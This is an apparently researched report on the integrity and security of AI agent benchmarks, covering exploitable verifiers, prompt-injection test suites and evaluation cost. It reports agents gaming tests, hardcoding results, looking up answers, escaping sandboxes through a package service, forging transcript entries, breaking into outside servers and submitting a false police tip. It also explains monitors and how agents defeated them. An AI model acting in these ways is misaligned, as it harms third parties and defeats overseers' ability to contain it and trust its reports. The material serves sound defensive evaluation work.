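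BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes. For each class, the last column lists the benchmarks in which it was a main reason the exploit worked.

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Repair | Main weakness in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The agent can change files or programs that the verifier uses | Run the verifier on a separate machine, on copies of the agent's work | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
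| Answers within reach | The agent can read the solution | Keep answers out of the agent's files and off the public internet | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Running the agent's text as code | The agent's answer can control the verifier | Treat the answer as data and check its format | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Unprotected model judge | The judge may follow instructions in the answer | Mark off the agent's text and add exact checks | None |
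| Loose text matching | A wrong answer can pass because it contains the right word | Require close matches and try out wrong answers | WebArena |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A skipped check or an error counts as success | Confirm that every check runs, and test an agent that does nothing | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting reported results | The verifier accepts a result that the agent could have written | Compute the result where the agent has no control | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
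| Needless permissions | The agent can do more damage with any other flaw | Allow only what each task requires | None |

Most of the flaws affect either one task or a whole benchmark. A shared environment is a less common flaw than faulty scoring logic, but it tends to expose every task at once.

An agent's patch can change how SWE-bench's tests report their results without fixing the bug. The evaluation harness accepts only a patch from the agent, but the patch is code, and the harness applies it in the same container that runs the tests and reports the results. Before running the tests, the harness restores the benchmark's own test files but leaves other files that the patch has added. It then accepts the results that the container reports.

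Terminal-Bench has a similar weakness, partly because it is open to any command-line agent. It achieves this by giving each agent a whole container, so the verifier has to inspect a machine that the agent has controlled. For a patch or a spreadsheet, the tester can copy the files to a clean machine and check them there. This is harder when the task is to set up a server, because the machine itself is the result, but the tester can still send requests from another machine, as a user would.

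The audits show how high a cheating agent could score, but they don't show that the scores on any leaderboard are false. BenchJack also started with the benchmark's source code and instructions to break it, which most agents don't have. Part of its WebArena exploit used a stand-in model that answered for both the agent and the judge. A model under test could not normally set this up, but a dishonest person running the test could. The results are therefore most worrying for leaderboards that accept scores from strangers.

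### Repairs that hold and repairs that fail

Wang, Li and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. Almost every repair stopped the original exploit, but BenchJack often found another when it attacked the repaired versions. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair then brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

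SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after the first repair, while other benchmarks stayed secure. The researchers attribute the difference to design. The secure benchmarks tended to have strong isolation, fixed scoring rules and a strict format for results. If an agent and its verifier share an environment, small code changes cannot separate them, so the benchmark must be redesigned.

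A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so a different or stronger agent might still find one. A repair can also make the verifier reject correct solutions, so the benchmark's authors should rerun the reference solution and correct variants of it after each repair.

Repairing a benchmark can also lower agents' scores under ordinary testing. CVE-Bench measures how well agents can attack software. ddkang reports in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that two repairs prevented agents from cheating and reduced their success rates, so some of the earlier successes had come from shortcuts.

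### Agents that look up the answer

If a benchmark's answers are public, an agent can look them up without tampering with the benchmark. In early SWE-bench runs with web access, Liu and Han found that agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. They discarded those runs and blocked all network access except to the model.

Agents fetched the fix in 71% of trials. They might have solved some of those tasks without it, but there is no way to tell which from the scores. New bugs have no published fix, so a score that depends on published fixes is a poor guide to how an agent will handle them.

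Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench in which an agent located the correct answer in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, or on the paper archive arXiv. The number is probably small partly because an AssistantBench agent first has to realize that its question belongs to a benchmark, whereas a SWE-bench agent is told which project contains the fix. The researchers' model judge may also have missed cases.

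Long runs give an agent more opportunity to realize that it is being tested. BrowseComp tests whether agents can find obscure information online. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe agents that, after processing about 30 million tokens on it, began to recognize that they were in a test and searched the web for the benchmark itself.

Agents can still take shortcuts when web access is blocked. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, Kapoor and colleagues saw agents write plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Testers can make this harder by running the finished code on inputs the agents have never seen.

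### When a test harms other people

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face's systems. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for the evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

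According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident makes task quality a safety concern, because an impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to attack the test. It also shows that hiding how a test works does not necessarily protect it. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they spent much of their effort trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not installed.

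Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when, on July 18, it opened a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip through the form there. Anthropic disclosed the incident, which did not involve cheating, in October.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. In the same disclosure, Anthropic said that Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for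 all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behavior.

### Defenses and their limits

Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which rely on the model's own good behavior, from outer protections, which are barriers around the model. They say current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. Instructions and training help but cannot guarantee containment. After incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic altered a transcript to include stronger signs that the environment was real. Claude Mythos 5 continued attacking even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

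Outer protections can fail too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents stay inside their test environments. A benchmark therefore needs several barriers that do not all depend on the same software.

#### Isolating the verifier

The verifier should run on a machine that the agent has never controlled, preferably after the agent has stopped. It should receive copies of the agent's work and treat any code in them as dangerous. These precautions don't depend on how the agent is built, so they suit an open benchmark well.

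Its main limit is that the software separating the machines can have flaws. During the July incident, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes. A verifier elsewhere on the same physical computer would have had less protection than one on a separate computer. Separate machines also cost more and take longer to set up.

#### Keeping the answers elsewhere

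No file the agent can read should contain answers or scoring rules, including files in the history of a code repository. Isolating the agent does not help if someone has already published the answers or rules. One part of NetArena, a test of managing computer networks, had all 5,000 of its questions and answers in a public repository.

An agent may also be able to deduce an answer that isn't stored anywhere it can access. In ExploitGym, agents must retrieve a "flag", a secret value that proves they broke into a system. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the METR investigation, reports that the agents found a cheat for every task within four hours by working out how the benchmark generates its flags. A new random secret for each run would probably have prevented this.

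#### Closing the network

Blocking the internet prevents most look-ups and protects outsiders, but it excludes some tasks. Liu and Han had to drop eight of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because checking them requires a public web service.

Agents can escape a sandbox through any service they can still reach. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but its agents could install software through an internal package service. They used that service to exchange messages, and later exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. A tester could instead install the necessary packages in advance or give each agent a separate, read-only copy of them. The agents would then have no shared service to communicate through, but they could not install any package the tester had not anticipated.

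#### Planting canary values

A canary is a random value hidden somewhere an agent doesn't need to look to do its task, such as in BrokenBench's answer file. If an agent repeats the value, it has accessed something it shouldn't have, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say the agent's score must not be trusted. Benchmark authors already put canaries in their data to detect whether a model was trained on it.

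Canaries are easy to add and work with any agent design, but they detect only agents careless enough to repeat them. An agent could read the answer file and submit the answers without including the canary. Copying from a decoy file of distinctive wrong answers would be easier to detect, because an honest agent would be unlikely to submit those answers. Neither method would detect an agent that changes its score without reading the answers.

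#### Paying for an attack before release

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an agent a budget, for example $10,000, to break the benchmark. If it fails, and honest agents can solve the tasks for less, high scores are more likely to reflect real ability. They present this as a way to make cheating more expensive, not as a guarantee against it.

The right budget for an attack depends on who might cheat. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the others would have to find the exploit again every time, so the cost of one task is a reasonable comparison. A dishonest developer could find an exploit once and build it into the harness, so the cost of the whole benchmark is more relevant. Running the most expensive browser agent in ERP-Bench on 300 tasks at about $77 each would cost roughly $23,000, so a failed $10,000 attack would offer little reassurance against such a developer.

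Agents that communicate can also share the risks of an attack. In July, some of them deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An attack by a single agent would not show whether a benchmark can withstand this kind of cooperation. The attacking model should also be at least as capable as the models the benchmark will test, which means repeating the attack as models improve.

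Wang, Li and colleagues provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark authors who lack the resources to run a large attack. One is whether a reviewer has asked what would happen if the agent controlled each thing the scorer reads.

#### Monitoring from outside the agent

A transcript is weak evidence if the agent can influence it. In July, agents found a way to make the transcript show a different command from the one they had run. More than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained false entries. All the false entries that investigators saw were small, easily noticed tests. The sample included only agents that had used the message board, so the figure is weak evidence of how common false entries are in ordinary runs.

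Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend using software outside the agent's environment to record which files the agent accesses, which tools it uses and what code it writes. A tester could also track outside information through the run to check whether an answer came from a web page. Such records work with any harness, as do the service logs in Claw-Eval. But these records do not cover what happens on a provider's servers, and an open benchmark may produce more data than people can read.

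Someone also has to act on the warnings. On June 27, eleven days before the July attack began to develop, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents exchanging messages through the package service, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a more automatic response, a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the transcripts of recent tests and found that models had made use of several mistakes in its sandbox setup, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

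A monitor that ends runs can also affect scores. An unfamiliar agent might explore its surroundings to find out which tools are available, and a classifier could mistake this for an escape attempt. Testers should report how many runs the monitor stopped and have a person review them, instead of silently counting them as failures.

### Tests that cannot be sealed

Containing agents conflicts with some of the reasons for building an open benchmark. Online Mind2Web, one of the tests in HAL, tests agents on real websites because copies cannot reproduce everything that happens on the live sites. WebArena avoids the danger of using live sites by hosting its own, but a high score there may not carry over to the real web, which keeps changing.

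A filter that lets agents read pages but not submit forms is a possible compromise. It would have stopped the false police tip, but it would also prevent testers from checking whether an agent can book a table. For tasks like that, testers need a copy of the site or the owner's permission. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to bug bounty programs, in which companies invite outsiders to look for vulnerabilities in their working systems. Unlike the owners of randomly selected web pages, those companies have agreed to the risk.

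Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a fixed set of tasks with a smaller live set. Results on the fixed tasks stay comparable over time, and the live tasks show whether an agent can handle current conditions. If the live set is small, the tester can watch those runs more closely, and a person can approve any action that affects someone else.

Remote agents exchange only messages with the benchmark, so the tester can easily keep the verifier and stored answers out of their reach, but can't stop them from searching the web for answers. Unpublished tasks reduce this risk, at least until participants save and share them. If a remote agent submits code, as in the PETSc benchmark, the tester also has to run that code in a sealed container so that it can't attack the judge agent's server.

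Native harnesses are hard to contain because some of their tools run on the vendor's servers. Even if a tester blocks every connection except the one to the model, the agent may still be able to use a search tool through that connection. Rodionov found a similar gap in Codex. The tester therefore has to turn off such tools in the product's settings and check the logs for attempts to use them.

Turning off search also changes the agent, which may then do worse than the version people use. A benchmark can therefore publish two scores, one with a closed network and one with search allowed. The closed score is better for comparing what models can work out for themselves. The open score is closer to the performance a buyer would get, provided the tasks are new enough that their answers are not online.

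## Testing an agent's security without knowing its design

An agent can be the target of an attack as well as the source of one. An email assistant reads whatever strangers send to its user, and a shopping agent reads whatever sellers put on their pages. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material to divert the agent from its user's task. The attack can work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal way to tell them apart. A company choosing between agents needs to know how often these attacks succeed against each one, but it usually can't see how the agents work inside.

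### An attack as a pair of end states

A neutral description of an attack resembles a neutral task. It covers the user's request, the content the attacker can write, and the change the attacker wants in the environment, but not the agent's prompts, tools or memory.

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to put a conference in the calendar, using the details in the organizer's email. An attacker controls that email and has added an instruction to forward the user's latest security code to an outside address. After the run, one check looks for the conference in the calendar. A second check looks in the sent folder for a message to that address containing the code. Both work for an assistant that calls functions, clicks buttons or writes a script. In 100 runs, the results might look like this:

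| | Code not sent | Code sent |
|---|---|---|
| Conference added | 45 runs: useful and safe | 15 runs: hijacked, but the user sees a normal result |
| Conference missing | 25 runs: safe but useless | 15 runs: hijacked, and the task failed |

The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, here 30%. Task success under attack is the share in which the agent completes the user's task, here 60%. A stricter version counts only successes without harmful side effects, which lowers the figure to 45%. A full report also includes task success without any attack, because a defense can interfere with ordinary work.

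Some attacks leave no suspicious trace in the final state. For example, a hotel's listing could contain text that makes an agent recommend that hotel, and the recommendation would look like any other answer. The test then needs a known best choice to compare the recommendation with.

### Putting attacks into tasks

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides such pairs of checks for four simulated settings, which are office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. It combines each of 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 cases. The attacker can write some of the content that tools return but can't change the user's request, the model or the agent's software. To take the test, an agent needs one function whose inputs are the request, a list of tools and the environment. Programs check whether the user's and attacker's goals were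 met, since an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judge.

The 2024 models solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. A generic message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first hijacked GPT-4o in up to 47.7% of cases. The rate fell to 7.5% when the agent had to choose its tools before reading any outside content. For example, an agent that has picked only a tool for reading email can't send any. This defense can't rule out an attack in the 17% of cases where the tools required for the user's task are also enough for the attacker's.

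AgentDojo attacks only its own tasks. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, describe a framework that adds attacks to other benchmarks, including tau-bench and the web tests in BrowserGym. A wrapper around the benchmark, called an attack gateway, inserts hostile content while the agent works. A short settings file names the part of the system that the attacker controls, the attack to use and the condition that counts as success. The same agent can then face a dishonest customer in one test and a dishonest seller in the next. These are some of the attack success rates without a defense:

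| What the attacker controls | Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer (tau-bench, airline) | Unauthorized compensation or upgrades | 29.3% | 2.7% |
| The product catalog (tau-bench, shop) | The user's personal data | 34.8% | 39.1% |
| A banner advertisement (WebArena, forum) | Make the agent follow hidden instructions | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| A pop-up advertisement (WebArena, forum) | Make the agent follow hidden instructions | 97.4% | 88.5% |

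Claude was far safer than GPT-4o against dishonest customers but slightly less safe against a dishonest catalog, so a single security ranking would mislead a buyer. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the rise in the attack success rate against Claude, from 2.7% to 39.1%, to the change in threat model. However, the agent's loop, the business and the attacker's goal also changed, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who the attacker is.

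### Why neither rate is enough

An agent that does nothing is never hijacked. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a defense that comes close to this. They used DoomArena to add data-stealing attacks to tau-bench and ran GPT-4o with several defenses, two of which stopped every attack:

| Defense | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Attack success |
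|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| A detector that looks for injections | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| A model that rewrites each tool result without suspicious instructions | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

By attack success alone, the last two defenses are equally good, but one of them makes the agent nearly useless.

Task success under attack can mislead in the other direction. In DoomArena's shop, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 48.4% of tasks despite the hostile catalog. In 18.0% of all runs, it completed the task but the attacker also got the user's data. Boisvert and colleagues call this the stealth rate, because a user who gets the expected result has little reason to suspect anything. That leaves 30.4% of runs in which the agent completed the task and the attacker didn't get the data.

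How much a drop in task success matters depends on how common attacks are. In the banner test, a judge model that ended the task whenever it detected an attack cut GPT-4o's attack success from 80.7% to zero. Task success under attack also fell from 11.4% to zero, because the framework counts a stopped task as failed. If ten tasks in 1,000 contained such a banner, the judge would prevent about eight hijackings but also stop about one task that the agent would have completed. False alarms on the other 990 tasks could stop more. When there was no attack, task success was 18.6% with the judge and 21.2% without it, although a difference that small may be chance.

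A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that stronger models tended to be easier to hijack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it. One attack asked the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack counted as successful only if the agent did both, so an agent that leaked the data without booking the hotel would count as safe. GPT-4o often did only one of the two, and the recorded success rate was 0%.

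Testers can check whether an agent is able to do the attacker's task by giving it the same task as an ordinary user request. If the agent can't complete the task then, its failure to complete it under attack is little evidence that it is secure. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that AgentDojo includes this check.

### When an attack assumes a particular agent

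Small details can make an attack work better on one agent than another. AgentDojo's generic message, which contained no names, succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. When the message addressed GPT-4o as Claude, the rate fell to 23.7%. Reusing an attack written for one model on another could therefore make the second model look about twice as safe. Using the correct names of both the user and the model raised the generic message's success rate by only 1.9 points, so leaving names out weakens the attack only slightly and treats agents more equally.

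An attack also has to appear where the agent will notice it. DoomArena's banners hide their text in labels that web pages provide for screen readers. The agents in the experiment read those labels, but an agent that works from screenshots would never see them. Its attack success rate would be zero, and the result would show nothing about whether it obeys planted instructions. The rate is the product of two probabilities:

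attack success = P(agent reads the planted text) × P(attacker's goal is met, once the agent has read it)

An agent that reads the planted text in half of its runs, and obeys it in 40% of those, obeys it in 20% of all runs. An agent that always reads the text and obeys it one time in five has the same rate, but a developer would fix the two agents differently. A tester can often estimate from outside how likely an agent is to read the text, and how likely it is to obey after reading, by having the email server or website log when it delivers the text.

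Faults in the benchmark can also lower an agent's score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found AgentDojo tasks in which the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill it had to pay. In other tasks, an agent failed if it sent one more message than expected, even if it had done what the user asked. Correcting these faults raised GPT-4o's task success under one attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

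They found a worse problem in Agent Security Bench, a test from 2025. It added the attacker's tools to the ones the agent had chosen and counted any use of the added tools as a successful attack. When GPT-4o could choose freely from a list that still included those tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the original rate came from the benchmark interfering with the agent's plan.

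### Attacks between agents

Agents that delegate work to other agents can receive hostile content from them too. In *A2ASecBench*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) test this for systems that use A2A. The attacker may be a user, an outsider who publishes false agent cards, or an agent that the system has already accepted as a partner. They attack a system built from the official A2A samples and set up for travel, healthcare and finance, in which a host agent passes work to three others.

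| Attack | What the attacker does | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near copies of a real agent's card | The system fails to pick the real card from 11 | 82–83% |
| Capability cloaking | Registers an agent with abilities its card omits | The system doesn't notice | 100% |
| Half-open task flooding | Starts many tasks and never supplies the input they wait for | Service breaks down | 100% |
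| Cycle overflow | Makes subtasks depend on one another in a circle | No final result arrives | 100% |
| Request forgery | Gets an agent to open a private internal address | A planted test string comes back | 100% |
| Script injection | Returns a file with a script inside | The file reaches the requesting agent | 100% |

Success means something different in each row. A system that picked a card at random would be wrong 91% of the time (10 in 11), so a rate of 82% is only somewhat better than guessing. The script injection test stops when the file arrives and doesn't check whether the script runs in anyone's browser. For capability cloaking, the effect on ordinary work is more informative than the success rate. With one cloaked agent in the system, scores on harmless tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

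*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 security benchmarks and finds that "attack success" has no consistent meaning across the field. It can mean that a model produced forbidden text, that an agent chose a malicious tool, or that money moved. The paper recommends separating three levels: a changed response from the model, a changed goal or action by the agent, and a verified harmful change in the outside system. The third level is the easiest to apply to agents of any design.

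A2ASecBench uses a scenario adapter to fit its attacks to new settings. A language model receives a formal description of an attack and a description of the target, then writes test cases that fit both. In the published experiments, the adapter fitted the attacks to three lines of business on one system. To try the attacks on other kinds of system, Li and colleagues had to rebuild them by hand. All six worked in a system based on the Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, with success rates of 98% to 100%.

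Only three of the six attacks could be rebuilt for LangGraph, a framework for building agents. LangGraph systems have no step in which agents discover one another, so there are no cards to forge, and they don't expose the waiting state that flooding exploits. LangGraph's results are blank for the other three attacks, so an average over all six would compare systems on different tests. The blanks also don't show that LangGraph resists those attacks.

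### The same attack for everyone, or an attacker who adapts

Giving every agent the same planted text makes results easy to compare, but it also lets a defense score well by recognizing that text. AgentDojo, one such test, has grown to 949 cases and is still in use; *StepGuard* (2026), for example, evaluates a guard model on it. But its standard attack now succeeds against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no added defense, so it is of little use for comparing defenses on that model.

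Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced the fixed text with an automatic attacker. A language model writes an injection, learns how many of several user tasks it hijacked, works out what probably went wrong and tries again. It gets six rounds for each combination of attacker goal and place to plant text. These are some of the attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
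|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's actions and checks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |

The fixed attack understates the risk for all four, and it also ranks them wrongly. PIGuard goes from first place to third.

The average also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. Under the adaptive attack, PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had fully specified the task and 54.2% when the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said, such as everything on an online to-do list. An injection can then look like one more item on the list. The same agent would therefore score differently on two benchmarks with different shares of such tasks.

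Stronger attacks succeed even more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most. Two of the defenses try to make the user's request stand out from untrusted text, one by marking the untrusted text and the other by repeating the request. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks beat them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search beat both more than 95% of the time. The rewriting defense that looked perfect on tau-bench is also vulnerable. In AgentDojo's team-chat setting, Bhagwatkar and colleagues raised attack success against it from 0% to 30% with deceptive templates and an attacker that knew about the defense.

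An adaptive attacker gives each agent a different test, which makes agents hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defense and mostly tested it on the benchmarks from its original evaluation. They warn that their figures don't necessarily allow comparisons between defenses.

They also argue against limiting how much computing the attacker can use, since a defense that can be broken with a day's use of rented processors isn't secure. Ma and colleagues object that such attacks often involved a person, which makes them hard to repeat or run at scale. Both are right, but about different uses. An agent claimed to be safe should be tested against the strongest attacker available, while a benchmark that compares agents has to give each one an attacker with the same resources. A limited attacker's success rate is a lower bound on the agent's real vulnerability.

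*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a compromise called a transfer attack, in which the tester develops hostile web pages against one agent and uses them unchanged on another. Every agent can face the same pages, which are harder to resist than a standard message if what fooled the first agent also fools others. The results will still favor agents that differ most from the one used for development.

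| Attacker | What it learns about the target | Attempts on the target before the test | Same content for every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | Nothing | None | Yes |
| Transferred from another agent | Nothing | None | Yes, if the tester uses one set of pages |
| Adaptive, with a budget | Successes only, or also its replies and actions | Six to ten rounds in these studies | No |
| Adaptive, without a set limit | Up to the model's internal values | As many as it takes | No |

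Baek and colleagues ask testers to report the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker adapted to the defense. Only seven of the 22 experimental studies they examined tested a defense. Such reporting makes results easier to interpret, but it doesn't make two attacks equal. In the web-agent study, the attacker could read the defense's explanations if it gave any, and otherwise the agent's replies and actions. An attacker can learn more from ten rounds against an agent that explains each refusal than from ten against one that doesn't. A tester who wants equal conditions can limit the feedback to success or failure, as Ma and colleagues did.

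The choice of automatic attacker also matters. AutoDojo's attacker did better than four earlier ones against most defenses, but another did better against DRIFT, and one tied with it against a defense called ROPE. AutoDojo's attacker was also sometimes weaker than the fixed text, partly because Ma and colleagues required its injections to be new. A safer rule is to count a case as hijacked if any attack in a published collection succeeds. When Debenedetti and colleagues did this with four wordings, attack success rose by another 10 points.

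### What a test from outside cannot locate

A test of end states can show whether an attack succeeded, but not which part of the agent stopped it or let it through. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack almost completely on its own, so any defense added to it would have seemed excellent. A buyer may not care which part stopped the attack, but a developer who wants to reuse the defense with another model does.

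Memory is harder to examine. An injection can enter an agent's stored notes in one session and cause harm in a later one. A tester can detect this by planting the injection in a first session, giving the agent a harmless task in a second and checking whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The result won't show whether the instruction survived in a memory database, a conversation summary or a saved file. A benchmark that clears the agent's memory before each assessment, as AgentBeats requires, would miss the attack if the two sessions fell in different assessments.

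Messages between an agent's sub-agents are usually invisible to an outside test too. Suppose one sub-agent reads a hostile instruction on a web page and passes it to the main agent, which ignores it. The test records a safe run, although a slightly different message might have worked. Studies of these weaknesses need access to the internal channel. Baek and colleagues describe one study that intercepts and changes messages between agents, and another that measures whether one agent can extract personal data held by its neighbor. Agents connected in a chain were especially vulnerable in the first study but leaked comparatively little in the second. An outside test would have to trigger each problem from the user's side, and it still couldn't identify the connection responsible. Ten of the 11 benchmarks in the review test only single agents.

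Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK*, propose measures that developers could calculate from an agent's internal records, such as how often it acts outside its assigned role. These measures could help locate a fault that an outside test has revealed. They would be hard to use on a public leaderboard, because developers would have to disclose their records and agree on what counts as an action. An agent with one model that writes scripts and an agent with five specialized sub-agents may not have comparable records.

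## Cost, noise and upkeep

Running an open benchmark requires paying for every attempt, repeating attempts enough times to rule out luck, and keeping the tasks working as the surrounding software changes. Each of these becomes harder as the benchmark supports more agents.

### What a large comparison costs

HAL's main evaluation cost about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run, according to Kapoor and colleagues. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on their comparison in Harbor. They ran 16 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 6,627 tasks, for a total of 318,096 attempts at about 94 cents each.

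The cost of a comparison is a product, so it rises quickly:

cost = models × harnesses × tasks × runs × average cost per attempt

At Harbor's average of 94 cents, a benchmark with 500 tasks would cost roughly this much:

| Design | Attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 harness, 1 run | 500 | $470 |
| 4 models, 1 harness, 1 run | 2,000 | $1,900 |
| 4 models, 3 harnesses, 1 run | 6,000 | $5,600 |
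| 4 models, 3 harnesses, 9 runs | 54,000 | $51,000 |

Even with their budget, Shi and colleagues had to economize. They ran each of the eight models in only two of the four harnesses, since running every combination would have doubled the cost. They also sampled the largest benchmarks, using 150 of the 210,630 questions in MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test.

The cost of any one agent can be far from the average. On the public leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues maintain, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% on Online Mind2Web in one harness for $1,577, while GPT-5 scored 42.3% in another for $171. Nine runs of the Claude agent would cost about $14,000.

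Both projects depended partly on donations. OpenAI and Google gave HAL credits for running their models, and Shi and colleagues had grants from the developers whose models they tested. Relying on donated credits makes it easier to include companies that want to take part, though it does not mean the donors influenced the results.

### How much an unchanged agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same agent is run repeatedly. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Within each set of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A developer who ran an agent once before a change and once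 after it could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not eliminate variation between runs. In theory the model then always picks the most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which token that is. Two runs on the same task at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

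An agent's average score can be steady even when its results on individual tasks are not. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports mostly single runs because of the expense, but includes six runs of its main agent with GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench. All six scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so it must have solved many tasks in some runs and failed them in others.

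The number of runs needed to detect a difference follows from the standard deviation σ of an agent's score between runs. If δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median σ of 1.5 points. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes two runs per agent, a 2-point difference takes nine, and a 1-point difference takes 36. At 94 cents per attempt, comparing two agents would cost about $1,900, $8,500 and $34,000 respectively. It therefore makes sense to save repeated runs for close comparisons, as long as the tester sets the number in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until a difference looks significant will eventually find one by chance.

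These figures may not carry over to current products. The three models solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, and scores have less room to vary when a model solves nearly all of them. Neither harness shortened its history, and results could vary more in products that do.

The formula also covers only chance variation on the same 500 tasks. Repeating the run, however many times, does not show whether a result would hold on other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) is an extreme case, with 52 runs per pairing on a single task. Those runs are enough to describe the variation on that task closely, but not to show which agent is better in general.

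### Comparing two agents task by task

A tester can get more out of the same runs by comparing the agents on each task, because a hard task then lowers both scores and cancels out. Only the tasks on which the agents disagree count. Suppose two agents each attempt 45 tasks once:

| | Agent B passes | Agent B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A passes** | 21 | 5 |
| **Agent A fails** | 1 | 18 |

Agent A passes 26 tasks and agent B passes 22, a difference of 8.9 points. The standard error of that difference is 5.3 points if the tester pairs the two agents' results on each task, and 10.5 points if the tester treats the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks.

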